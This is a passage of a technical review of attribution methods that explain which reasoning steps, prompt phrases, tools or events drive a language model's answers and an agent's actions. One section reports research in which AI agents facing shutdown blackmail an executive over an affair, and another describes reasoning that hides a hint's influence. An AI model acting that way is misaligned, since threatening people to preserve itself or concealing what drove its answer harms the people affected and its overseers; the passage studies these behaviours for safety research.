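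Forcing the model to answer right after a step tests what it can conclude from the text so far without more reasoning, so this method gives planning steps too little credit. "Let me convert this to decimal first" may determine the rest of a solution, but it doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately.

### Shapley values over steps

Gao used Shapley values because deleting one number at a time misses redundant information. If a model relies on a number that appears in three places, blanking out combinations of numbers gives each place a third of the credit. A reader objected that a Shapley value assumes the players, here the numbers, can join in any order, while order matters in a text.

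*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rewriting problem by scoring mathematical expressions in worked examples that the experimenter puts in the prompt. The model didn't write these expressions, so the method is closer to the experiments on prompts than to a test of the model's own reasoning. For each expression, it samples up to $m$ coalitions of each size, which takes at most $2mn^2$ runs for $n$ expressions. With 20 expressions and 10 samples per size, that is 8,000 runs, while testing every coalition would take about a million.

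Its value function multiplies the model's average log-probability for its output by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong:

$$v(S)=\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p(y_\ell\mid S)\Bigr)\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}].$$

As printed, the formula usually gives a correct answer a lower value than a wrong one, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and a wrong answer always gets zero. An expression that turns a wrong answer into a correct one would therefore usually lower the value. The scores make sense only if the software measures confidence in some other way.

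Xin and colleagues then count the expressions with positive average scores in a set of examples, and report that this count has a "robust monotonic correlation" with accuracy. Across three models, five data sets and three prompt lengths, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82, and 8 of the 45 were negative. On the school maths set GSM8K with one worked example, the total number of expressions, which can be counted without Shapley values, predicted accuracy about as well as the count of positive ones for two of the three models.

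*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies Shapley values to an agent's own steps. A step counts as present if the analyst keeps the agent's original action, and absent if the agent chooses again. Shah tested this on a simulated failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent chooses again. The failure rate is therefore 0.09 if the analyst keeps neither original action and 1 if the analyst keeps both. These rates give each step an exact score of 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

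Choosing again at one step and letting the agent continue gives a different result. A new first choice lowers the failure rate by 0.91, because it also leads to a new second choice. A new second choice alone lowers it by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61 because the first includes much of the second. For the same reason, an early step that has nothing to do with a failure can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step where choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. This rule finds the last chance to prevent the failure, but in the simulated case it would identify only the second step, although both were necessary.

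Shah's coalitions can also produce inconsistent transcripts. If the agent looks up a different order in its first step while the analyst keeps the original refund in its second, the refund may no longer match the order. Strongly linked steps cause another problem, which *SkillShapley* (2026) describes for written procedures that agents follow. Removing a middle step may make the whole procedure fail, so a large Shapley value can mean only that the later steps need some step in that position.

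### Resampling

Resampling lets the model write a replacement for a step and continue from there. To test step M, the analyst keeps everything before it and has the model write the rest 100 times. The analyst then has the model write another 100 continuations with M left in place, and compares the outcomes of the two sets. The new text fits its context because the model wrote all of it.

The difficulty is that many replacements may say the same thing as M. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore compare only continuations that begin with a different idea. Write $S_i$ for the original sentence, $T_i$ for its replacement, $A$ for the answer when $S_i$ stays and $A'$ for the answer after resampling. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

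$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the sentences count as different if the similarity between their embeddings is below a fixed threshold. The second formula defines the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

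Suppose the agent refunds in 90 of the 100 continuations after M. Of 100 replacements it writes for M, 60 are similar to M and lead to refunds 90 percent of the time. The other 40 differ from M, and 20 of them lead to refunds. Comparing all 100 replacements with M gives a KL divergence of 0.10, while comparing only the 40 different ones gives 0.51. If the agent always rewrote M, as in the first example, there would be no different replacements and the importance would be undefined.

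Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten difficult maths problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the model wrote 100 continuations from each sentence. Calculations scored highest in importance with forced answers, whereas plans and expressions of doubt, including those where the model went back to reconsider, scored highest with resampling. A smaller model showed a similar pattern.

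One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The forced-answer test didn't show this change at sentence 13 because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

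The group also blocked the model's internal attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20 on average, although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention isolates a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also includes its indirect ones.

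### Blackmail and self-preservation

Counterfactual importance checks only the replacement sentence. The model may drop an idea there and return to it three sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently an idea returns. They resample from the original sentence and look for the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to it. If the similarity is above a threshold $\tau$, they resample again from there, and repeat until the idea stays away. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds that its idea survives:

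$$R(S_i)=\min\Bigl\{k\ge 0:\ \max_j\,\cos\bigl(S_i,\,T^{(k+1)}_j\bigr)\le\tau\Bigr\}.$$

Here $T^{(k+1)}_j$ is sentence $j$ of the continuation in round $k+1$, cos is the similarity of two embeddings, and a maximum number of rounds stops the search. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all } j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr].$$

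Macar and colleagues used both in a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on agents that act against their employers. An AI agent called Alex manages a company's email. Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

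Sentences in the chains of thought that appear to state a self-preservation motive, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

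If the outcome is still uncertain, two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same distribution would have a KL divergence of about 0.01 by chance alone. The average scores are well below this, which suggests that the researchers pooled many continuations or that blackmail was often almost certain by the time these sentences appeared, so the sentences could do little to change the outcome.

The higher scores for planning sentences are weaker evidence than they seem. Counterfactual++ importance selects continuations by what the model wrote later, so it loses the main advantage of an experiment, random assignment. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the reason for the missing plan. The same selection would probably exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences too, if they tend to appear in continuations that lead to blackmail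 anyway, which makes their low scores more convincing.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly after-the-fact justification, but they call the result a null finding, not proof that the models lack a self-preservation motive. In the first example, M scored zero because B was always present. Similarly, the emails about the shutdown are always in Alex's prompt, so they could make the model act to preserve itself whether or not it writes a sentence about survival.

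### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different chain of thought by the same model. For resampling, they had the model write many possible next sentences and chose those with the intended meaning.

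The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the blackmail rate very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. One reason may be that the resampled sentences fit the surrounding reasoning better. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, but when the model had just written that another person might have Kyle's passcode, its own "However, that's speculative" referred directly to that idea.

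The immediate reactions differed less. The model changed its plan straight after 64.7 percent of handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of resampled ones. It ignored 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of the resampled ones. On maths problems, it instead ignored more of the resampled sentences (32.3 percent) than the handwritten ones (9.2 percent). A failed handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that an idea has no influence on a decision. However, the results don't establish that resampled text always has more effect.

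### A hint that the model never mentions

A model's reasoning may not mention an important influence on its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

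They then moved the first sentence of this text into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint acted through many small choices in the reasoning about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30 percent less often in chains of thought written with the hint.

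In such a case, a chart that scores each sentence would give every sentence a low score, even though the text as a whole determines the answer. The researchers chose the 40 questions because the hint worked on them, so the questions are not typical. In earlier work they cite, more than 80 percent of hints failed to change the answer.

Combining many chains of thought makes small effects easier to measure. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and applicant name, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. For another, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points.

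The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on the model's decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. But the sentence preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time, so a surrogate fitted to logs would probably have ranked it first.

### Judging importance by reading

Resampling is slow, so people often read a chain of thought, or have a judge model read it, to find the steps that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether this works. They define a step's importance as its advantage,

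$$A_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer from the text before step $t$. This is the same change in value that *SPRM* derives for steps with a fixed order, and the advantages add up to the total rise from the first step to the last. Unlike the KL divergence, an advantage shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely. In the earlier refund example, M raised the refund rate from 0.5 to 0.9, but the KL divergence would be the same 0.51 if M had lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1.

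Du and colleagues generated 1,800 solutions to 180 maths problems with each of three small Qwen3 models, with thinking mode turned off. They estimated every $V$ from 50 continuations. The difference between two such estimates can have a standard error of 0.1, so they looked for lasting changes across neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95 percent likely to have changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, and the second raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

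Only 1.8 percent of the smallest model's steps were consequential on the main test set. Du and colleagues asked four models, ranging from that smallest model to one with 32 billion parameters, to find these steps. They also trained versions of the models for the task. The score in this table is 1 for a perfect ranking of the steps and about 0.02 for a random one. The ceiling is the score from using one half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half.

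| Type of solution | Trained models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Ended in the correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Without training, the best judge scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. The results for wrong answers may be better partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easier to identify. The judges were also much smaller than today's strongest models, which might do better.

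No reader could judge a step's advantage perfectly from the text alone, because the advantage depends on what the model would have written instead. The same sentence, M, has an advantage of 0 for an agent that always writes it and up to 0.8 for one that hardly ever does. A reader who knows the model well may be able to guess which case applies.

Du and colleagues also tested hints, using 100 moral dilemmas and a slightly different setup. Without a hint, 58 percent of the chains of thought contained a consequential step. With a hint that an expert favoured one answer, only 15 percent did, because the model was usually almost certain to give that answer from the start. This fits the gradual effect that Macar and colleagues found. Macar and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt, which revealed the influence carried by the reasoning text, whereas Du and colleagues kept it there, so it could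 lead the model back to the answer after any resampled step.

Du and colleagues' measurements do not establish their conclusion that, in thinking mode, more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The smallest model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61 percent of its solutions in thinking mode, compared with 24 percent without it. But the continuations from the first step include a full chain of thought, so a high chance of success from that step shows only that the model reliably solves the problem once it has reasoned. Forcing the model to answer before any reasoning would test whether it needs the reasoning.

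### Looking inside the model

All these experiments measure how text affects later text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, also changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They wrote 250 puzzles about invented words that each required two to six lookups in a list of facts. The model had to write down the result of every lookup.

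For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the lookup would give a different word, and recorded the model's activations where it wrote that word. They then inserted these activations into the original run without changing the text. If the model uses what it wrote, the final answer should change to a specific word they had worked out beforehand. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to that word in 76.9 percent of 851 trials, compared with 11.3 percent when they inserted the activations at a random place. When they edited the written word instead, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2 percent of 873 trials.

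Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how often a model uses its stated steps. That may be right, but the internal method also misses some cases where the model uses the information. When they inserted activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, the answer changed only 83 percent of the time. So nearly half of the gap between the two methods could come from the internal method's limitations. The gap was largest with two lookups (20.2 percentage points) and smallest with six (6.6).

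The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its stated steps less often, in 54.8 percent of trials, and its rate fell from 68.4 percent on puzzles with two lookups to 29.7 percent on those with six. The larger model's stated steps usually contribute to its answer on puzzles like these. But the puzzles depend on explicit lookups, so the figures may not apply to decisions about refunds or blackmail.

### Similarity, length limits and cost

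The results of resampling depend on how the analyst judges similarity. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because this was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, even if most of them only reword the original. Embeddings can also give a high similarity to "I may refund this order" and "I may not refund this order", which have opposite consequences. The researchers warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements count as different. An analyst can at least read a sample of the pairs near the threshold and repeat the calculation with a different threshold.

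A length limit on the continuations can create false turning points. Suppose a model needs 3,000 more tokens to solve a problem, but each continuation may use only 1,000. The success rate stays near zero until 1,000 tokens of work remain and then jumps, although nothing special happened at that point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) checked for this by comparing each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens.

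Across 89 maths problems and two small models, only 1 of the 178 cases passed the test for a partial solution whose value a fresh attempt could not match. In the nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, though, continuing the earlier reasoning always succeeded more often than starting again with the same total allowance. With a larger allowance, fresh attempts usually caught up. The earlier reasoning mostly saved the models work and seldom led them to answers they couldn't otherwise reach.

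Resampling also requires a lot of computation. *Thought Anchors* used roughly 290,000 continuations to analyse 20 solutions to ten maths problems. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs, and suggest choosing the resampling points more selectively. For a single refund, the analyst could start with five points spread over the agent's reasoning, and add more only between neighbouring points whose refund rates differ. This would miss a step that raised the rate if another step lowered it again before the next point.

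## Tests of agent attributions against a reference answer

Attribution software produces a ranking for every run, whether or not the ranking is correct. Checking a ranking requires an independent reference answer. Researchers have obtained one by asking people to read the run and mark what mattered, by planting a cause themselves, or by changing one thing and measuring the effect on the outcome.

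These reference answers can disagree. Suppose the refund agent acts only on phrase A ("keep customers happy") and ignores phrase B, the refund permission. Most people who read the transcript would mark B as the cause because it mentions refunds. Deleting each phrase separately and rerunning the agent would point to A. An experimenter who had added A to a prompt that previously produced no refunds would know that A was the cause before running any attribution method.

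### What readers think mattered

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain any action an agent takes, including actions that wouldn't be logged as failures. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a late parcel and a service agent issues a refund because its memory contains records of earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

Their method first scores whole events, such as a message, a retrieved memory or a tool's result. It reveals the run to the model one event at a time and records the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The score of event $C_i$ is the gain when it appears:

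$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

If the probability of the refund is 0.02 after the customer's message, 0.8 after the memory and 0.9 after the agent's own reasoning, the memory gets a score of 3.7 and the reasoning gets 0.1. Each score is a Shapley value with a single permitted order, like the credit for reasoning steps in *SPRM*. If two events carry the same information, the earlier one gets all the credit.

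Within the highest-scoring events, the method then scores each sentence $s$ by adding two numbers. The "drop" is the fall in log-probability after deleting the sentence from the text so far, $H$. The "hold" compares the sentence on its own with the full text:

$$\underbrace{\log p(a\mid H)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)}_{\text{drop}}+\underbrace{\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H)}_{\text{hold}}=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s).$$

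The full-text terms cancel, so the score compares the sentence alone with the rest of the text. It ranks sentences in the same order as the average of the effects of adding the sentence to an empty text and deleting it from the full one. For the refund prompt's two active phrases, A gets ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 and B gets +0.69, so B ranks above A, as it does by Shapley value.

Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have led to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's highest-scoring sentence was correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, which fits a surrogate model to the results of random deletions. These percentages match 15/16 and 13/16, so the test probably had 16 items, with a difference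 of two correct answers between the methods.

Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. It is an especially odd test of leave-one-out scores, because each score is the measured effect of deleting a sentence. Annotators who choose a different sentence are guessing about an effect that the experimenter has measured. Du and colleagues found that language models were poor at identifying the consequential steps in a chain of thought by reading it, and people may have similar trouble.

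The annotators were probably right in these eight runs, because the researchers built the scenarios around clear influences, such as an instruction hidden in an email. Readers of ordinary runs have less evidence of what influenced the agent.

### Two benchmarks of recorded runs

Eight runs are too few to show where a method fails. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,351 runs from three existing test suites. The agent carries out the user's task in some runs, does something unsafe in others, and refuses in the rest.

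A language model chose the main cause of each action from the earlier events. A program checked that the cause came before the action, a language-model reviewer checked that the choice made sense, and labels that failed went back to a language model for repair. Chen and colleagues also mention human review, but not as a step in the validation procedure they describe. The labels are judgements, like a judge model's labels on logs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible causes.

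They tested the event-by-event gain and leave-one-out on 1,349 of the runs. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows the score for always naming the event immediately before the action.

| Behaviour to explain | Runs | Event-by-event gain | Leave-one-out | Always the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | 409 | 62% | 37% | 29% |
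| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, the event-by-event gain did no better than always naming the previous event. Leave-one-out did better, but its accuracy also depended heavily on how far back the cause was. For refusals, it found 95 percent of causes that came immediately before the refusal and 45 percent of earlier ones. For unsafe actions, it found 85 and 37 percent.

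When the agent was carrying out the task and the cause was further back, leave-one-out found only 12 percent of the causes. The cause in such runs is typically the user's request, and later steps often repeat its content. Deleting the request then changes little, just as deleting one of two copies of an instruction would. The event-by-event gain favours the first copy, which is probably why it did better here.

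For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps that prepared the attack and the steps that carried it out. The three events that leave-one-out ranked highest included, on average, 64 to 90 percent of the steps that carried out the attack, depending on the test suite, but only 21 to 29 percent of the preparation. A security team that relied on these scores would often miss how the attack began.

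Looking for a single main cause may also be a mistake, because one action can contain several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the customer's original request. An auditor who asks "Why this action?" could be asking about either the decision to cancel or the choice of reservation.

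Log-probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose the refund agent's action is a tool call that contains a four-digit order number. Until the number appears in the run, the model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, so the event that reveals it raises the action's log-probability by about 9.2. Raising the probability of a refund from 0.2 to 0.9 adds only 1.5. The order lookup would therefore rank first even if the manager wanted to know why the agent gave the money back. Scoring only the choice of tool would avoid this.

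For each action, Liu and colleagues pose a question about which policy governed it, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers, and people with experience of agent systems checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2 percent of the 109 cases they both checked, but across the benchmark at least one of them flagged 17.6 percent of the answers because another source was also plausible. They settled those cases by discussion.

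The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. Its weights are not public, so small open models computed the scores in its place. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-by-event gain | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 38% | 57% | 54% |

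Liu and colleagues' method has the small model choose between the actual action and a version without the detail the question is about. It measures how sensitive that choice is to each word of the run, and gives extra weight to words that resemble the question. The other methods don't use the question, so they return the same ranking for every question about an action. That puts them at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain Granite's 0.1 percent. With Granite, the event-by-event gain put the correct source in its top three 42 percent of the time, but almost always ranked another event first.

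To test whether their rankings follow the question, Liu and colleagues took 40 runs and asked about a different aspect of the same action. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct source is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. The mean fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when scored against the original question's source, but was 0.70 when scored against the new question's source.

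A combination of the three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the correct source 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which just read the run and the question. The combination was much better at finding the governing policy (86 percent against 54) but much worse at finding where a value came from (37 against 68). When it got a value's source wrong, it usually picked a later mention, such as the step where an agent reused a ZIP code, rather than the tool result that first supplied it.

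The benchmark tests whether a method can trace information through a record, which is what many auditors need, but not whether it can identify what caused the model's actions. On runs by an open model, some other models ranked the sources better than the acting model did, even though they were less likely to take the same actions. That would be unlikely if the reference answers described what caused the acting model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues write that the traces do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model.

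### Planted causes

When an experimenter plants the cause of a failure, the correct attribution is known in advance. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated payment systems in which messages arrive late, twice or never, and an agent that acts on them can lose money. Sharma took cases that the agent handled without loss, injected known faults and checked that a loss appeared. Of the 545 episodes, 365 had a planted cause. In the other 180, the agent's own policy caused the loss. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so replaying an episode with one message restored showed exactly how that change affected the outcome.

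Leave-one-out, which repairs one message at a time, found the cause in all 169 episodes with a single fault and in all 126 where two faults were harmful only together. It failed in all 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, because the loss remained after one was repaired. Shapley values split the credit between the two faults and identified the cause every time. This result is the strongest case for Shapley values over leave-one-out, though perfect scores would be much harder to reach with noisy language models.

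Sharma also tested a method that scored only the agent's actions, as many agent attribution methods do. It found none of the 365 planted causes and attributed all of them, a total of $114,383, to the agent. It had no feature for a lost message, so it could not have identified one even with more data. Similarly, if a faulty tool gives the refund agent the wrong order total, a chart of prompt phrases will still divide the refund among the phrases.

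Tests with planted faults can be too easy. In an early version of Sharma's test, every fault was harmful, and a rule that picked the earliest faulty message scored 100 percent. Sharma then added harmless faults, and the rule's score fell to 7 percent on single faults. Shah's simulated failure had only one decoy, the irrelevant third step.

### Scores for tools and written instructions

Developers may want to know which tools an agent needs. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the tools as features. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and uses embeddings to measure how similar in meaning each reply is to the one the agent gives with all of them. With eight tools, it uses about 130 of the 256 subsets.

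Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and tools such as a calculator, stock prices and Wikipedia. Three repeats on nine prompts gave similar scores, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945. The scores are therefore repeatable, but they could still be consistently wrong. In another check, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the response's similarity to the one produced with all tools by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring tool reduced it by only 0.05. This check is nearly circular, because the same drops in similarity are used to calculate the scores.

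The most informative check added four tools that should score zero because they were irrelevant, including an alarm and a hotel-booking service. The tool that a person would expect the agent to use scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and came first for six of seven prompts. But the expected tools were obvious, and a log of the agent's tool calls might have identified them just as well.

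The scores also depend on similarity, not correctness. GPT-4o-mini can probably work out (5+6)*3 without help, yet the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 on that prompt. Task success is a better measure for developers who want to remove tools.

*SkillShapley* uses task success. It splits a written procedure into blocks and runs an agent with every combination of them. The procedure for filling in offer letters had 10 blocks (1,024 versions), the one for repairing factory schedules had 9 (512), and the one for parsing dialogues had 11 (2,048). The agent attempted three test cases with each version.

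To compare rankings, the experiment removed the top-ranked blocks one after another and recorded the average success rate over all versions that lacked them. Success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking and more slowly with leave-one-out. However, the measure favours scores that average over many versions. For the first block removed, the average success rate of the versions without it is

$$\bar v_{-i}=\bar v-\tfrac12\beta_i,$$

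where $\bar v$ is the average over all versions and $\beta_i$ is the block's Banzhaf value. The block that causes the largest first drop is therefore always the one with the highest Banzhaf value, which tends to be close to the Shapley value. A test that deleted single blocks from the complete procedure would favour leave-one-out instead.

Leave-one-out had a weakness here: many blocks tied, because with three test cases a success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Shapley values average over hundreds of comparisons and separate the blocks more finely, but part of that separation may be noise. If every attempt were a coin toss, a score in the ten-block procedure would have a standard error of about 0.06. The agent ran at temperature 0, which makes its output less random, so the true error is probably smaller. Even so, one block's score of −0.02 in that procedure is only weak evidence that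 the block does harm.

The content of the blocks makes the ranking more believable. The block that scored −0.02 only explains why Word documents split up placeholder text. A block that scored 0.12 in the scheduling procedure shows the agent when to consider moving a job to another machine. One would expect instructions that change the next decision to matter more than background facts, but that is again a judgement of plausibility. Deleting the low-scoring block and running more test cases would show whether it matters.

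### Effects measured by intervention

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank methods for agents by the strength of their evidence. They put altering a run and replaying it at the top, above tracing which information reached a decision and above signals of progress. They also note that the text of a run may not be enough to replay it, because tools have hidden states, some actions are irreversible and outside services change.

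The score also depends on how a step is altered. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if any correction leads to success. Proposing more corrections therefore makes more steps look responsible. If each correction has a 10 percent chance of rescuing the run by luck, five of them give even a harmless step a 41 percent chance of being held responsible. The score shows where the run could have been repaired, which may be well after the original mistake.

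Interventions can also test a fitted model's predictions. The agent in *TRACER* (2026) shortens old tool results to save space, and an outcome model predicts how later costs would change if the agent kept one tool's results in full. *TRACER* tested these predictions by replaying the agent from saved snapshots with and without that change. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the predictions, and the predicted direction was right 84 percent of the time. Each measured effect came from only three pairs of runs, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

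*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) runs a similar test of SHAP inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using sentences from film reviews. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts internal features, which are recurring patterns in the numbers that a model computes. A feature may correspond to something recognizable, such as praise.

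They trained classifiers to predict from the internal features whether a review was positive, and averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. They then strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

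The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For the linear classifier, a feature's averaged score is its weight in the classifier multiplied by how much stronger the feature is, on average, in the 2,000 sentences than in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

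Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values. Among features active in the sentence, the average correlations with direction were weak but positive, at 0.14 and 0.09.

For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. Getting the same ranking from two attribution methods therefore does not confirm that the ranking is correct.

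Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on text they had edited. When they added a short clause with a positive or negative word, SHAP distinguished the internal features that had changed from the others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only positive or negative word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

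The figures of 0.26 and 0.28 are not estimates of SHAP's accuracy on prompts, because they come from one layer of a small, old model and a single task. More importantly, the SHAP values explained the classifiers, while the effects came from GPT-2 itself. The same mismatch arises when SHAP explains a surrogate fitted to an agent's logs, but not when scores come from deleting phrases and running the agent again.

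The procedure is easier to apply to other prompts than the numerical results are. Before relying on a chart of scores for the refund prompt, the analyst could choose five or ten edits that the manager might make, write down the change in the refund rate that the scores imply for each, then run each edited prompt 100 times.

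## How people read attribution charts, and how to draw them

A manager who sees "B: 0.5" on a chart also makes a prediction about the refund agent, usually without writing it down or checking it. The prediction's accuracy depends partly on how the manager interprets the chart. Researchers have tested how people read SHAP plots, highlighted prompts, displays of reasoning and ordinary data graphs.

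### Data scientists and SHAP plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists would find faults planted in a data set with the help of explanation charts. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers replaced age with 38, the average, so the predictions jumped at that age. They also included education under two names, which splits its importance between two bars.

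Eleven employees of a large technology company explored the data. Five used the SHAP software package, and six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so an analyst can plot it directly. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age, and only three about education, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant saw the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

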